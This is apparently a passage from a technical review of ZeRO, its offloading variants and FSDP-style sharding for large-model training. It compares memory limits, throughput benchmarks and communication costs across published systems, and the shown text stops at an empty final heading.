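Rajbhandari and colleagues tested ZeRO on up to 400 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Each has 32 GB of memory and a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second (125 teraFLOP/s). The chips sat in servers of 16, with fast links inside each server and slower ones between servers. The software could divide optimizer states and gradients but not yet parameters, so the paper's figures for stage 3, including the trillion parameters on 1,024 chips, were calculated rather than measured.

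### Measured and predicted limits

The paper sets measured limits beside predicted ones only for stage 1:

| Chips | Chips sharing each layer | Ordinary data parallelism, predicted | Ordinary, measured | Stage 1, predicted | Stage 1, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 128 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| 256 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 30.4 | 25 |
| 512 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 60.8 | 50 |
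| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 20 | 121.6 | 100 |

*Largest model in billions of parameters.*

With stage 1, the measured sizes fall about 18% short of the theoretical maximum in every row, although Rajbhandari and colleagues write that they match it. Ordinary data parallelism falls short by 35% to 38%, so stage 1 raised the measured limit almost fivefold, rather than the predicted 3.8 times. One possible reason for the larger shortfall without ZeRO is the temporary buffer for gradients, which ZeRO can keep at a constant size. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a 32-bit buffer for all the gradients takes about 5 GB. In the first row, the model states of the largest model that fits take about 21 GB per chip without ZeRO and 26 GB with stage 1, also a difference of about 5 GB.

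The measured limits in the last two rows may have been scaled up from smaller tests, though the paper does not mention this. The rows list 512 and 1,024 chips, but the team had access to only 400, according to its appendix. Each limit is also about twice the one above it, as it would be if the team had scaled up smaller results.

The comparison also gives no batch sizes, and these matter a great deal. In a separate test on 400 chips, the team fixed the batch at 16 sequences for each group of 16 chips that shared the layers. Stage 1 then ran a model of only 40 billion parameters. The team added ZeRO's other measures and recorded the largest model each time:

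| Measures in use | Largest model (billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 40 |
| Stage 1, with activations divided among the 16 chips | 60 |
| Stage 2 | 50 |
| Stage 2, with divided activations | 140 |
| Stage 2, with divided activations moved to main memory | 150 |

The figure of 50 billion is an inference. The appendix lists a model of that size for this test, and stage 2 without divided activations is the only setting left for it.

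The memory formulas show why neither measure achieved much alone. For the model with 40 billion parameters, model states take about 11 GB per chip and the stored layer inputs about 13 GB. Stage 2 reduces only the memory for states. With it, the model with 50 billion parameters needs 8 GB per chip for its states but 17 GB for its inputs. With both measures, the model with 140 billion parameters needs 22 GB for its states and 3 GB for its inputs. Much of the increase in model size therefore depended on dividing activations, which requires tensor parallelism.

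### Results for stage 2

Stage 2 trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 128 chips without model parallelism, while ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, which announced the first release in February 2020, put the limit for stage 1 at 6 billion. The largest published models of the time, such as Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, all required model parallelism. With stage 2, a researcher could train a model of that size without rewriting its code.

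With tensor parallelism inside each server, stage 2 ran a model of 170 billion parameters on 400 chips. The paper does not compare these results with its formulas. The formulas predict limits of 15.2 billion and 200 billion parameters for the two tests, so the measured sizes of 13 billion and 170 billion are about 15% lower. Both tests used small batches, with two sequences per chip for the smaller model and less than one per chip for the larger. Running the largest model also required keeping its activations in main memory.

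For models of 8 to 100 billion parameters, the 400 chips together averaged about 15 petaFLOP/s, or about 38 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is 30% of the peak. Above 100 billion parameters the speed fell slightly, because the model left too little memory for large batches. For models trained without model parallelism, the paper reports an average of over 40 teraFLOP/s per chip, while Microsoft's May 2020 post *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed* gives 37.

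Between 64 and 400 chips, doubling the number of chips more than doubled the training speed of a model with 60 billion parameters. Each added group of 16 chips took over part of the optimizer states and gradients, which freed memory on the other chips. By the stage 2 formula, the model states take about 21 GB per chip with 64 chips but less than 10 GB with 400. The team used the free memory for larger batches, raising the number of sequences per group from 16 to 64, so the chips did more arithmetic for each exchange of data.

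However, the total batch grew from 64 sequences to 1,600, a 25-fold increase on about six times as many chips. The test measured arithmetic per second, not how fast the model learned. A developer who has to keep the total batch fixed would not get the same speed-up. Rajbhandari and colleagues considered these batches small enough not to slow learning. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, the largest comes to 1.6 million tokens, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for the critical batch size of their largest models.

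### The eightfold and tenfold gains

Rajbhandari and colleagues report an eightfold increase in model size and a tenfold increase in speed over the best existing system, Megatron-LM, which is Nvidia's software for tensor parallelism.

The eightfold gain compares 170 billion parameters with about 20 billion, the largest model that Megatron-LM could train at an acceptable speed within one server. The paper also says that Megatron-LM could not scale efficiently beyond 40 billion parameters, which would make the gain about fourfold. Megatron-LM could run the 170-billion-parameter model too, but only slowly, so the claim is about the largest model that runs efficiently, not the largest that fits in memory.

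The tenfold gain in speed comes from models of around 100 billion parameters. To fit them, Megatron-LM had to split each layer across several servers, where the bandwidth of a link drops from 300 to 12.5 GB/s. It also had little memory left for data:

| Model (billion parameters) | Megatron-LM: chips per layer | Megatron-LM: total batch | ZeRO: chips per layer | ZeRO: total batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
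| 8 | 8 | 400 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 40 | 32 | 48 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 128 | 6 | 16 | 800 |
| 170 | 256 | 2 | 16 | 300 |

*Batches in sequences.*

The difference in batch size is partly a real benefit of ZeRO, since saving memory makes room for more data. Rajbhandari and colleagues also note that they compared speed per chip and that Megatron-LM sometimes ran on fewer chips, which reduced its communication. But few developers would choose to train a model of 100 billion parameters by splitting every layer across eight servers and processing six sequences at a time. Pipeline parallelism suits slow links between servers much better, and GPipe and PipeDream already implemented it. Rajbhandari and colleagues argued that pipelining needs large batches and is hard to apply to some models, but they did not include it in their tests.

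In September 2020, Microsoft itself added pipelining to DeepSpeed and ran a trillion-parameter model on 800 V100 chips at 47 teraFLOP/s per chip. Sixteen chips shared each layer, and the 50 resulting groups formed a pipeline. One copy of the model took up all 800 chips, so ZeRO had nothing to divide. Microsoft first reached a trillion parameters by splitting the model, with fewer chips than the 1,024 in its calculation for stage 3. The tenfold gain is therefore over tensor parallelism alone, and Nvidia's later comparison used a stronger baseline that included pipelining.

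### ZeRO-Offload

Dividing model states among chips helps only developers who have many chips. In *ZeRO-Offload*, Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) used the host computer's main memory to train large models on one or a few chips. They worked with Nvidia's DGX-2 servers, which have 512 GB of memory on their 16 chips and 1.5 TB of main memory. The server's ordinary processors (CPUs) can also do some of the computation, but they are far slower than a V100, and the link between them and the chip carries only 32 GB/s.

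Ren and colleagues decided what to move by working through the training step:

- The forward and backward passes stay on the chip. Their arithmetic grows with both the number of parameters and the size of the batch, which is too much for a CPU. The 16-bit parameters stay there too, because both passes use them.
- The update moves to the CPU, since its arithmetic grows only with the number of parameters.
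- The optimizer states move to main memory, so the CPU can update them without sending them over the link.
- The gradients also move to main memory. They have to reach the CPU for the update anyway, so storing them there adds no traffic.

For each parameter, the link carries 2 bytes of gradient to the CPU and 2 bytes of updated parameter back. Ren and colleagues show that any scheme that offloads a whole kind of model state needs at least this much traffic. The chip permanently holds only 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. Moving only the gradients would leave 14 bytes on the chip, while moving only the optimizer states would leave 4. Optimizer states are the first to offload because they take up three quarters of the memory, the chip doesn't need them during the forward and backward passes, and updating them takes little arithmetic.

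The CPU can still slow training down. Updating 10 billion parameters took 14.8 seconds with PyTorch's version of Adam for CPUs and 2.6 seconds with a version that Ren and colleagues wrote, compared with 1 second on a V100. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), which describes a newer offloading system, notes that parameters are normally scattered across main memory, which makes it hard for a CPU to process them in parallel. ZeRO-Offload therefore joins them into one continuous list.

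For small batches, ZeRO-Offload can also delay each update by one step, so that the CPU works on it while the chip processes the next batch. The chip then computes gradients with slightly outdated parameters. In tests with eight sequences at a time, the delay raised training speed by 12% to 59%. Ren and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model for 100,000 steps to check the effect on learning. The loss fell slightly more slowly at first than without the delay, but caught up after about 5,000 steps.

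On a single V100, ZeRO-Offload ran models of up to 13 billion parameters, compared with 1.4 billion for PyTorch alone. The formula of 2 bytes per parameter gives a limit of 16 billion, so the largest model again fell short of the limit by close to a fifth. A model with 10 billion parameters ran at 40 teraFLOP/s, while PyTorch reached 30 teraFLOP/s with its largest model. But the speed tests used batches of 512 sequences, which the chip processed in small portions. If each sequence had 1,024 tokens, as in GPT-2, one training step would take about 13 minutes, so a CPU update of under 3 seconds would hardly affect the measured speed.

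With several chips, ZeRO-Offload builds on stage 2. Each chip sends only its own share of the gradients to main memory, and the CPUs update the shares in parallel. However, every chip still holds all the 16-bit parameters, so adding chips does not raise the limit of 13 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues exceeded this limit by adding tensor parallelism, and ran a model of 70 billion parameters on one 16-chip server at over 30 teraFLOP/s per chip. With tensor parallelism alone, the same server could run at most 15 billion parameters.

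Offloading lost its speed advantage once there were enough chips. For the model with 10 billion parameters, ZeRO-Offload was slightly faster than stage 2 on 32 chips because it left room for larger batches. On 64 or more, stage 2 was faster because it had enough memory for similar batches, without the delay of transfers to and from the CPU.

### ZeRO-Infinity

*ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) combined offloading with stage 3. The system can move each chip's share of the model states to main memory or solid-state disks. A DGX-2 server has 28 TB of disk storage, more than 50 times the memory on its chips. The paper counts 20 bytes per parameter instead of 16 because it includes a 32-bit copy of the gradients. At that rate, the model states for a trillion parameters take 20 TB and fit on one server's disks.

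The difficulty is moving the data fast enough. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues calculated how many operations a chip performs for each byte it moves, where t is the number of tokens per chip:

| Data | Operations per byte moved | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | t | 70 GB/s |
| Optimizer states | t/4 | 1,500 GB/s |
| Stored activations | 24 × width of the layer | 1–4 GB/s |

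*Bandwidth for efficient training on V100 chips; for activations, with one stored input per layer.*

The first row comes from counting the operations and the bytes moved in one training step. With activation checkpointing, each token requires about 8 operations per parameter. The chip loads the 16-bit parameters three times, for the forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass, and writes out the gradients once. That moves 8 bytes per parameter, or one byte for every t operations in a step of t tokens. A V100 reached about 70 teraFLOP/s on these models when data transfers didn't slow it down. At that speed, with one sequence of 1,024 tokens, it needs about 70 GB/s for the transfers to take no longer than the computation, so that the software can run both at the same time without delaying the chip.

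Optimizer states need far more bandwidth. Reading and writing them moves 32 bytes per parameter, and the update cannot start until the backward pass has finished, so the transfers cannot overlap with computation. To spend 90% of the time on useful arithmetic with two sequences per chip, the system would need nearly 1.5 TB/s, more than a V100 gets from its own memory. Optimizer states can still be moved off the chip first because the CPUs update them where they are, so they never cross the link to the chip. ZeRO's division also lets all the servers update their shares at the same time, which combines their bandwidth. The disks of 64 servers together provide about 1.5 TB/s.

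Parameters do have to cross the link, and a single link delivers only about 12 GB/s. Like FSDP, ZeRO-Infinity therefore gives every chip a slice of each layer. All chips load their slices at once and then exchange them over the fast links between chips. This lets one 16-chip server load parameters at a combined 48 GB/s from main memory or 25 GB/s from disk, and each added server increases the rate.

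The software also prepares parameters up to three operations ahead. While the chips compute one operation, they exchange the parameters for the next, copy those for the second from main memory, and read those for the third from disk. When a layer is too wide to fit on a chip, the software splits its matrix into tiles and runs them one after another. In a test with badly fragmented memory, this raised the largest possible width from about 8,000 to 64,000.

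On one server of 16 chips, the largest models were as follows:

| Method | Largest model (billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.4 |
| ZeRO-Offload | 13 |
| Stage 3, chip memory only | 20 |
| Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism combined | 20 |
| ZeRO-Infinity with main memory | 70 |
| ZeRO-Infinity with disks | 1,000 |

The third row gives a measured limit for stage 3, which the first ZeRO paper could only calculate. The formula with 16 bytes per parameter gives 32 billion parameters, and the measured limit is 38% lower. With the 20 bytes that ZeRO-Infinity counts, the formula gives 25.6 billion, and the measured limit is 22% lower. Combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism reached the same size, so stage 3 did not fit a larger model on one server than the older methods did. Its advantage was that developers did not have to rewrite their models. For main memory,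 ZeRO-Infinity gives a limit of almost 100 billion parameters in its text but 70 billion in its appendix. The appendix figure is closer to the 75 billion that 1.5 TB can hold at 20 bytes each.

ZeRO-Infinity ran a model with 32 trillion parameters on 512 chips in 32 servers. Combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism could handle only about 650 billion. The fiftyfold gain comes mostly from using the servers' disks, which hold 56 times as much as the chips' memory.

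The paper gives speeds for models of up to 20 trillion parameters. At 500 billion, ZeRO-Infinity was about as fast as the older combination. Its speed peaked at 49 teraFLOP/s per chip, then fell to 43 at 10 trillion parameters and 34 at 20 trillion. The paper attributes the last drop to very small batch sizes, because main memory had little room left for activations. It presents ZeRO-Infinity as a way to avoid model parallelism, but its runs with 5 to 20 trillion parameters also split each layer across four or eight chips.

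Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* (2021) adds that about a hundred servers could train models with over 100 trillion parameters. This is a projection, because the measured runs used at most 32 servers.

### Running a model and training it

Most of these tests measured memory and speed over a limited number of training steps. Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, was the only large model in the first ZeRO paper to go through a full training run. For ZeRO-Offload, Ren and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model and fine-tuned BERT-Large. The ZeRO-Infinity paper does not report training any model to completion.

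The measured speeds allow an estimate of how long full training would have taken. The table applies the rule of 6 operations per parameter and token, and assumes 157 billion tokens, the amount that Shoeybi and colleagues used for their model of 8.3 billion parameters:

| Method | Parameters (billion) | V100 chips | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 13 | 128 | 40 | 1 month |
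| Stage 2 and tensor parallelism | 100 | 400 | 38 | 2.4 months |
| Tensor and pipeline parallelism | 1,000 | 800 | 47 | 10 months |
| ZeRO-Offload | 10 | 1 | 40 | 7 years |
| ZeRO-Offload and tensor parallelism | 70 | 16 | 30 | 4 years |
| ZeRO-Infinity | 1,000 | 64 | 44 | 11 years |
| ZeRO-Infinity and tensor parallelism | 20,000 | 512 | 34 | 34 years |

These times are optimistic because developers would normally train larger models on more text. If the reported speeds include recomputed activations, the real times would also be up to a third longer. Stage 2 let its users fit larger models in memory and still finish training them. ZeRO-Infinity could fit models far larger than the same chips could train from scratch in a practical time. Microsoft acknowledged in 2021 that a model with 30 trillion parameters could require chips and links 100 times faster. That speedup would cut the 34 years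 in the last row to about four months.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, is a more realistic use because it needs much less data. ZeRO-Infinity ran at over 40 teraFLOP/s per chip on one server with models of up to 100 billion parameters. At that speed, fine-tuning a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens would take about two days. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues estimated that a developer using the older combination of methods would need more than eight servers just to fit the model.

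### Offloading systems since 2025

Newer hardware has changed which data are worth moving. Nvidia's GH200 puts a GPU and a CPU in one package, connected at 900 GB/s, almost 30 times the rate in the DGX-2. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperOffload*, found that ZeRO-Offload left the GPU of a GH200 idle for 40% to 50% of each step. One cause is that the CPU waits for all the gradients before updating any parameters, because the software first checks the gradients' overall size and scales them down if they are too large. SuperOffload starts the update early and checks afterwards whether it was valid. It can also keep parameters in main memory and stream them to the GPU, which the faster link makes practical.

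SuperOffload trained models of up to 25 billion parameters on one GH200 and 50 billion on four. It was up to 2.5 times as fast as earlier offloading systems. Lian and colleagues also report that it was faster than training without offloading at every model size they tested, so offloading need not slow training on this hardware.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went further and stored all the model states permanently in main memory. The GPU receives one layer's parameters at a time, computes with them and sends the gradients back. *Horizon-LM* (2026) also argues for organizing training around main memory, because earlier offloading systems still organize it around the GPU. With this design, main memory limits the size of the model, while the GPU's memory limits the size of a layer and the batch.

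On one H200 chip with 1.5 TB of main memory, MegaTrain trained a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, the largest in its tests. The largest dense model had 72 billion. MegaTrain stores 12 bytes per parameter, without a separate 32-bit master copy of the weights, so the 120-billion-parameter model takes up 1.44 TB, almost all of main memory. On a GH200, MegaTrain trained a model with 14 billion parameters 1.84 times as fast as DeepSpeed's stage 3 with offloading.

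Yuan and colleagues intend MegaTrain for fine-tuning and other work after the main training run, especially at universities. They cite a survey of 167 US universities in which only two had more than one H100 chip available per student on average. MegaTrain sustained over 250 teraFLOP/s with a model of 32 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip would need almost four years to train the model from scratch on 157 billion tokens.

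Disks remain much slower than main memory. *MLP-Offload* (2025) describes a system that spreads optimizer states over several kinds of storage, which it uses in parallel. For models of 40 to 280 billion parameters, it completed training steps 2.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed's stage 3. In *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026), using disks for optimizer states and activations reduced the main memory needed by 60% to 80% but slowed training by 30% to 50%. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of disks. For large models, moving the optimizer states first was again the best choice.

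Developers with large clusters use offloading on a smaller scale. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an option in Nvidia's training software that moves optimizer states to main memory during the forward and backward passes and brings them back for the update, which the GPU still performs. For DeepSeek-V3, this freed 15 to 20 GB per GPU and added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step. Optimizer states and master copies took 32.1 GB per GPU, or 16% of the memory in use, so the memory freed was at most a tenth of the total.

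## Benchmarks against other ways of splitting a model

Fitting a model in memory is useful only if the chips can train it quickly enough. Microsoft's first tests compared ZeRO with tensor parallelism alone. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested ZeRO stage 3 against a stronger method that combines tensor, pipeline and data parallelism.

### Nvidia's comparison

The combination uses tensor parallelism among the eight chips of a server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across several copies of this arrangement, so that each method suits the links it runs on. Narayanan and colleagues also cut the pipeline's idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one long group. With v groups per chip, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the chips exchange v times as many activations.

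The team used Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, whose servers hold eight A100 chips of 80 GB each. They built DeepSpeed's stage 3 into their own training software, so both methods ran the same model code. One model had 175 billion parameters and the design of GPT-3, and the other had 530 billion. The batch stayed at 1,536 sequences for the first model and 2,240 for the second, each of 2,048 tokens, while the number of chips grew:

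| Parameters (billion) | Chips | Stage 3 (teraFLOP/s per chip) | Combination (teraFLOP/s per chip) | Stage 3 (days) | Combination (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 384 | 144 | 153 | 90 | 84 |
| 175 | 768 | 88 | 149 | 74 | 43 |
| 175 | 1,536 | 44 | 141 | 74 | 23 |
| 530 | 640 or 560 | 138 | 171 | 169 | 156 |
| 530 | 1,120 | 98 | 167 | 137 | 80 |
| 530 | 2,240 | 48 | 159 | 140 | 42 |

*Days are estimates for training on 300 billion tokens. In the fourth row, stage 3 used 640 chips and the combination 560.*

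On the fewest chips, the combination was 6% faster per chip than Stage 3 for the smaller model and 24% faster for the larger one. The 24% comparison is not quite like-for-like, because the team ran Stage 3 on 640 chips with a larger batch after it ran out of memory on 560 chips with four sequences per chip.

With about twice as many chips as in the smallest test, the combination was 70% faster than stage 3 for both models, which is the figure Narayanan and colleagues quote in their summary. With four times as many, it was more than three times as fast. Increasing the number of chips from 768 to 1,536 did not speed up stage 3, which took 74 days with either number.

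The combination also ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 163 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is 52% of the peak counting recomputed operations and 39% without them. The team estimated that training this model on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days.

### Why stage 3 stopped getting faster

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the gap to communication between servers, and a short calculation for the 175-billion-parameter model supports this. At stage 3, each chip receives about three numbers per parameter in every step. At 2 bytes each, that makes about 1,050 GB, however many chips take part. The computing time per chip does shrink as chips are added, because each one processes fewer tokens. With activation checkpointing, a token takes 8 operations per parameter, and these chips managed about 150 teraFLOP/s when they did not have to wait for data:

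| Chips | Tokens per chip | Computing time per step (s) | Actual time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 8,192 | 76 | 82 |
| 768 | 4,096 | 38 | 67 |
| 1,536 | 2,048 | 19 | 67 |

*Computing times are calculated; actual times follow from the reported days of training.*

The figures fit a communication time of about 67 seconds per step. On 384 chips, computation took longer than that and overlapped with most of the communication. On 768 or more, the chips spent much of each step waiting for communication. Receiving 1,050 GB in 67 seconds works out to 16 GB/s per chip, and each chip's network card could handle 25 GB/s. The same calculation for the larger model gives 17 GB/s.

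The combination sends roughly a hundredth of stage 3's traffic between servers. On 1,536 chips, each chip holds 1/96 of the smaller model and averages its gradients with 15 others, which takes about 7 GB per step. Passing activations along the pipeline adds about 1 GB, or a few times that if each chip holds several groups of layers. Tensor parallelism exchanges about 270 GB, but only over the links inside a server, which carry up to 600 GB/s according to Xu and colleagues.

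The combination also becomes less efficient when chips are added at a fixed batch size. Each pipeline receives fewer microbatches, so its idle time rises from about 3% of the useful time on 384 chips to 11% on 1,536, not counting the reduction from using extra groups of layers. The combination's measured speed per chip fell by 8%.

Stage 3 could have run faster on the same network. In principle, a server could receive each parameter only once, using its eight network cards together at 200 GB/s, and then pass it to all eight chips over the internal links. The three transfers would then take about 5 seconds per step, less than the computing time even on 1,536 chips. The result probably reflects how 2021 software used the network, as well as how much data stage 3 moves.

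Narayanan and colleagues tested stage 3 only without model parallelism, and noted that adding tensor parallelism might improve its scaling. Microsoft had likewise left pipelining out of its tests, so each company compared its own method with the simplest form of the other's.

### Compressing the traffic

ZeRO++, Microsoft's 2023 response, keeps a second copy of the parameters in each server and compresses the data that still has to cross the network. Compressing a large matrix by rounding its numbers to 8 bits loses too much detail if they all share one scale, and a test model trained this way diverged at the start. ZeRO++ therefore divides each matrix into small blocks, each with its own scale.

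Gradients are harder to compress because the chips must add them together. In the usual scheme, partial sums travel around a ring of chips. If these sums were compressed, each chip would have to unpack the sum, add its own gradients and compress the result again, so rounding errors would build up. In ZeRO++, the chips exchange compressed gradients directly and add them at higher precision. They do this first within each server and then between servers, because a direct exchange among all chips could put more data on the network than the uncompressed ring.

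The ZeRO++ paper reports tests on 384 V100 chips, in servers of 16, with a slow and a fast network. For a model with 138 billion parameters, the results were:

| Network per server | Tokens per chip | Stage 3 (teraFLOP/s per chip) | ZeRO++ (teraFLOP/s per chip) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 2,000 | 20 | 38 | 90% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 1,000 | 11 | 22 | 94% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 2,000 | 48 | 55 | 16% |
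| 800 Gbit/s | 1,000 | 34 | 44 | 30% |

ZeRO++ helped most where stage 3 was weakest, on the slow network and with few tokens per chip. The largest speed gain in these tests was 116%, for a model with 18 billion parameters. Training with ZeRO++ on a 200 Gbit/s network was about as fast as training without it on an 800 Gbit/s network.

The compression may still make the model learn slightly less. Microsoft trained a 350-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens and reports a final loss about 1% higher with all of ZeRO++'s measures than with ordinary stage 3. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, so making up the difference would take about a fifth more compute. That would cancel the 16% gain on the fast network. The loss matched ordinary stage 3 when the team left the gradients uncompressed, but this loses part of the speedup.

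### Dividing the model within small groups

MiCS, a system from 2022, reduces traffic without compression. Like FSDP's hybrid sharding, it keeps a complete set of model states in each small group of chips, so only gradients travel between groups.

Microsoft compared MiCS with ZeRO++'s second copy of the parameters on four servers. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, MiCS was 5% faster than stage 3 with about 1,000 tokens per chip and 1% slower with 2,000. MiCS ran out of memory at 18 billion parameters, but ZeRO++'s second copy still fitted because it duplicates only the 16-bit parameters, not the optimizer states.

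The gain can be much larger on a big cluster. Mittone and Aldinucci (2026), in *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 512 A100 chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. A training step took 12 seconds with full sharding and 1.8 seconds with hybrid sharding. Gathering parameters across the whole cluster made the forward pass take 12 times as long.

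Mittone and Aldinucci also report that the model learned worse with hybrid sharding, although the two methods should be mathematically equivalent. They suggest that adding numbers in a different order changed the rounding. But the runs lasted only 64 steps, too few to show how a finished model would compare. Their own method was faster still, at 1.5 seconds per step. It lets groups of chips train separately for eight steps and then averages their parameters, which changes how the model learns as well as how the chips communicate.

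Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to Frontier, where the two devices in a GPU package exchange data at 200 GB/s, but the eight devices in a server share 100 GB/s to other servers. They gathered parameters only within a package. On 384 devices, a 20-billion-parameter model trained up to 2.4 times as fast as with stage 3 and 1.7 times as fast as with ZeRO++. Speed per device stayed at 94% of its small-scale level.

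The scheme that gives this speed also limits the size of the model. The 16-bit parameters and gradients take 1.25 bytes per parameter on each device, and a second copy of the parameters in 8 bits adds half a byte. A device with 64 GB can therefore hold about 36 billion parameters, which is the limit that Xu and colleagues give. Stage 3 was attractive because adding devices allowed a larger model, but adding devices does not raise this limit.

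*FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by putting the extra copy in the host computer's main memory. The system saves the parameters there after the forward pass, and each chip reloads a slice for the backward pass. The paper found that a chip could load 16 GB from main memory in 0.6 seconds, while gathering it from another server took 0.9 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 6.7 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. On four servers, the system was up to 41% faster than stage 3 for models of 10 to 30 billion parameters and could fit the same batch size. For fine-tuning that changes under 1% of the parameters, it was up to 100 times faster, because it sends the unchanged parameters over the network only once.

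### Combining stage 3 with pipelining

*ZeroPP* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a combination that Nvidia's comparison had left out. It kept pipeline parallelism between servers but used stage 3 instead of tensor parallelism inside each server. ZeroPP sends a group of microbatches through the same layers one after another, so the chips need not gather a layer's parameters again for every microbatch.

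Stage 3 then moves less data than tensor parallelism when the number of tokens in the group exceeds 4.5 times the layer's width. For a layer as wide as GPT-3's (12,288), the group needs about 27 microbatches if each is a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, or seven if each sequence has 8,192 tokens.

Tang and colleagues report training up to 33% faster than with the usual combination, at similar memory use. Part of this gain comes from a better pipeline schedule. No other chip is waiting for the gradients of the weights, so each chip delays computing them until it would otherwise be idle.

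### FSDP systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent work on FSDP tries to remove smaller delays within each chip. FSDP2, PyTorch's current version, converts the parameters to a lower precision for every microbatch and copies them into and out of communication buffers. Nvidia's Megatron-FSDP keeps the converted parameters and avoids most of the copying. veScale-FSDP divides the parameters into uneven slices, which suits 8-bit formats and optimizers such as Muon that work on whole matrices.

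*SS-HSDP* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three with its own system, which arranges the parameters one way for computing and another for updating without storing them twice. On 128 chips, the new system's hardware utilization was up to 21.7% higher than the fastest rival's, and it trained up to 1.33 times as fast as FSDP2. The team had to rebuild veScale-FSDP themselves, so their version may not perform the same as the original.

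Communication can also slow down the arithmetic it overlaps with. Xiang and colleagues found that the standard communication software occupied 10% to 20% of a chip's processing units, and one type of matrix multiplication took 51% longer while the software ran. They moved the transfers to separate copying hardware on the chip. This raised speed by 9% for their largest workload but lowered it by a third for the smallest, where the chips could not overlap the slower start of each transfer with arithmetic.

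The number of messages matters too. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes a system for Huawei's Ascend chips, reports 1,087 all-gathers and 531 reduce-scatters in one training step for a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 processors.

Xiang and colleagues found that utilization hardly depended on how widely the parameters were spread. On 128 chips, their system reached 30.3% utilization for one model when all the chips shared the parameters and 30.4% when groups of 32 did. Mittone and Aldinucci's sixfold gain from smaller groups came from a cluster four times as large, with little work per chip. Hybrid sharding helps when communication takes longer than computing, but otherwise it mainly uses more memory.

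### How utilization falls as chips are added

Almost all of these results come from teams testing their own systems. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) had no new method to promote when they wrote *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. Several of them worked at Meta, whose engineers developed FSDP, but their findings are unfavorable to FSDP.

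They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with FSDP on 8 to 2,048 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with two sequences of 4,096 tokens per chip. Up to 128 chips, nearly all the communication took place while the chips were computing. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the speed per chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips processed only 10 times as many tokens per second. Each chip's power use fell by only 6%, so the energy needed per token rose by half. These runs kept the gathered parameters in memory between the forward and backward passes. Full stage 3 moves 50% more data and would probably have slowed down more.

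The amount of data per chip was nearly constant in this test, so it cannot explain the decline. Fernandez and colleagues point to the group operations. Ordinary data parallelism uses an all-reduce, which the standard software can organize as a tree, so the number of successive steps grows slowly as chips are added. For the all-gather and reduce-scatter that FSDP needs, the software offered only a ring, which adds a step for every chip. Stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO send no more data than ordinary data parallelism, but they can still lose speed on large clusters for this reason.

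In these runs the total batch grew with the number of chips, but a developer cannot keep increasing it past the critical batch size. The researchers therefore also tested a fixed batch of 32 sequences, choosing the best mix of methods for each cluster size. Utilization fell from 40% on 16 chips to under 15% on 256. A batch this small exaggerates the problem, but utilization also fell by more than 30% between 512 and 2,048 chips in larger tests with models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. No way of splitting the model avoided the decline, because each chip had too little work to do.

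On 256 chips, some combinations of FSDP with tensor or pipeline parallelism trained a 7-billion-parameter model faster than FSDP alone, even though the model fit in memory without them. Splitting the model over a few chips leaves fewer members in each data-parallel group, which shortens the communication ring. This result supports the caveat in Nvidia's comparison that ZeRO stage 3 might scale better with model parallelism.

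Within a single server, communication matters less. Kurzynski and colleagues measured where FSDP lost time on eight AMD chips and found that the largest loss came from the chips running below their top clock speed. Processing one sequence at a time instead of two or more reduced the speed by about 30%.

A university benchmark is less informative. In *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) conclude that DeepSpeed was faster than Megatron-LM in every configuration on a server with eight chips. But they ran Megatron-LM without its main feature, tensor parallelism, and it was still faster with one sequence per batch, processing 10,936 tokens per second to DeepSpeed's 7,488.

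### When each approach is faster

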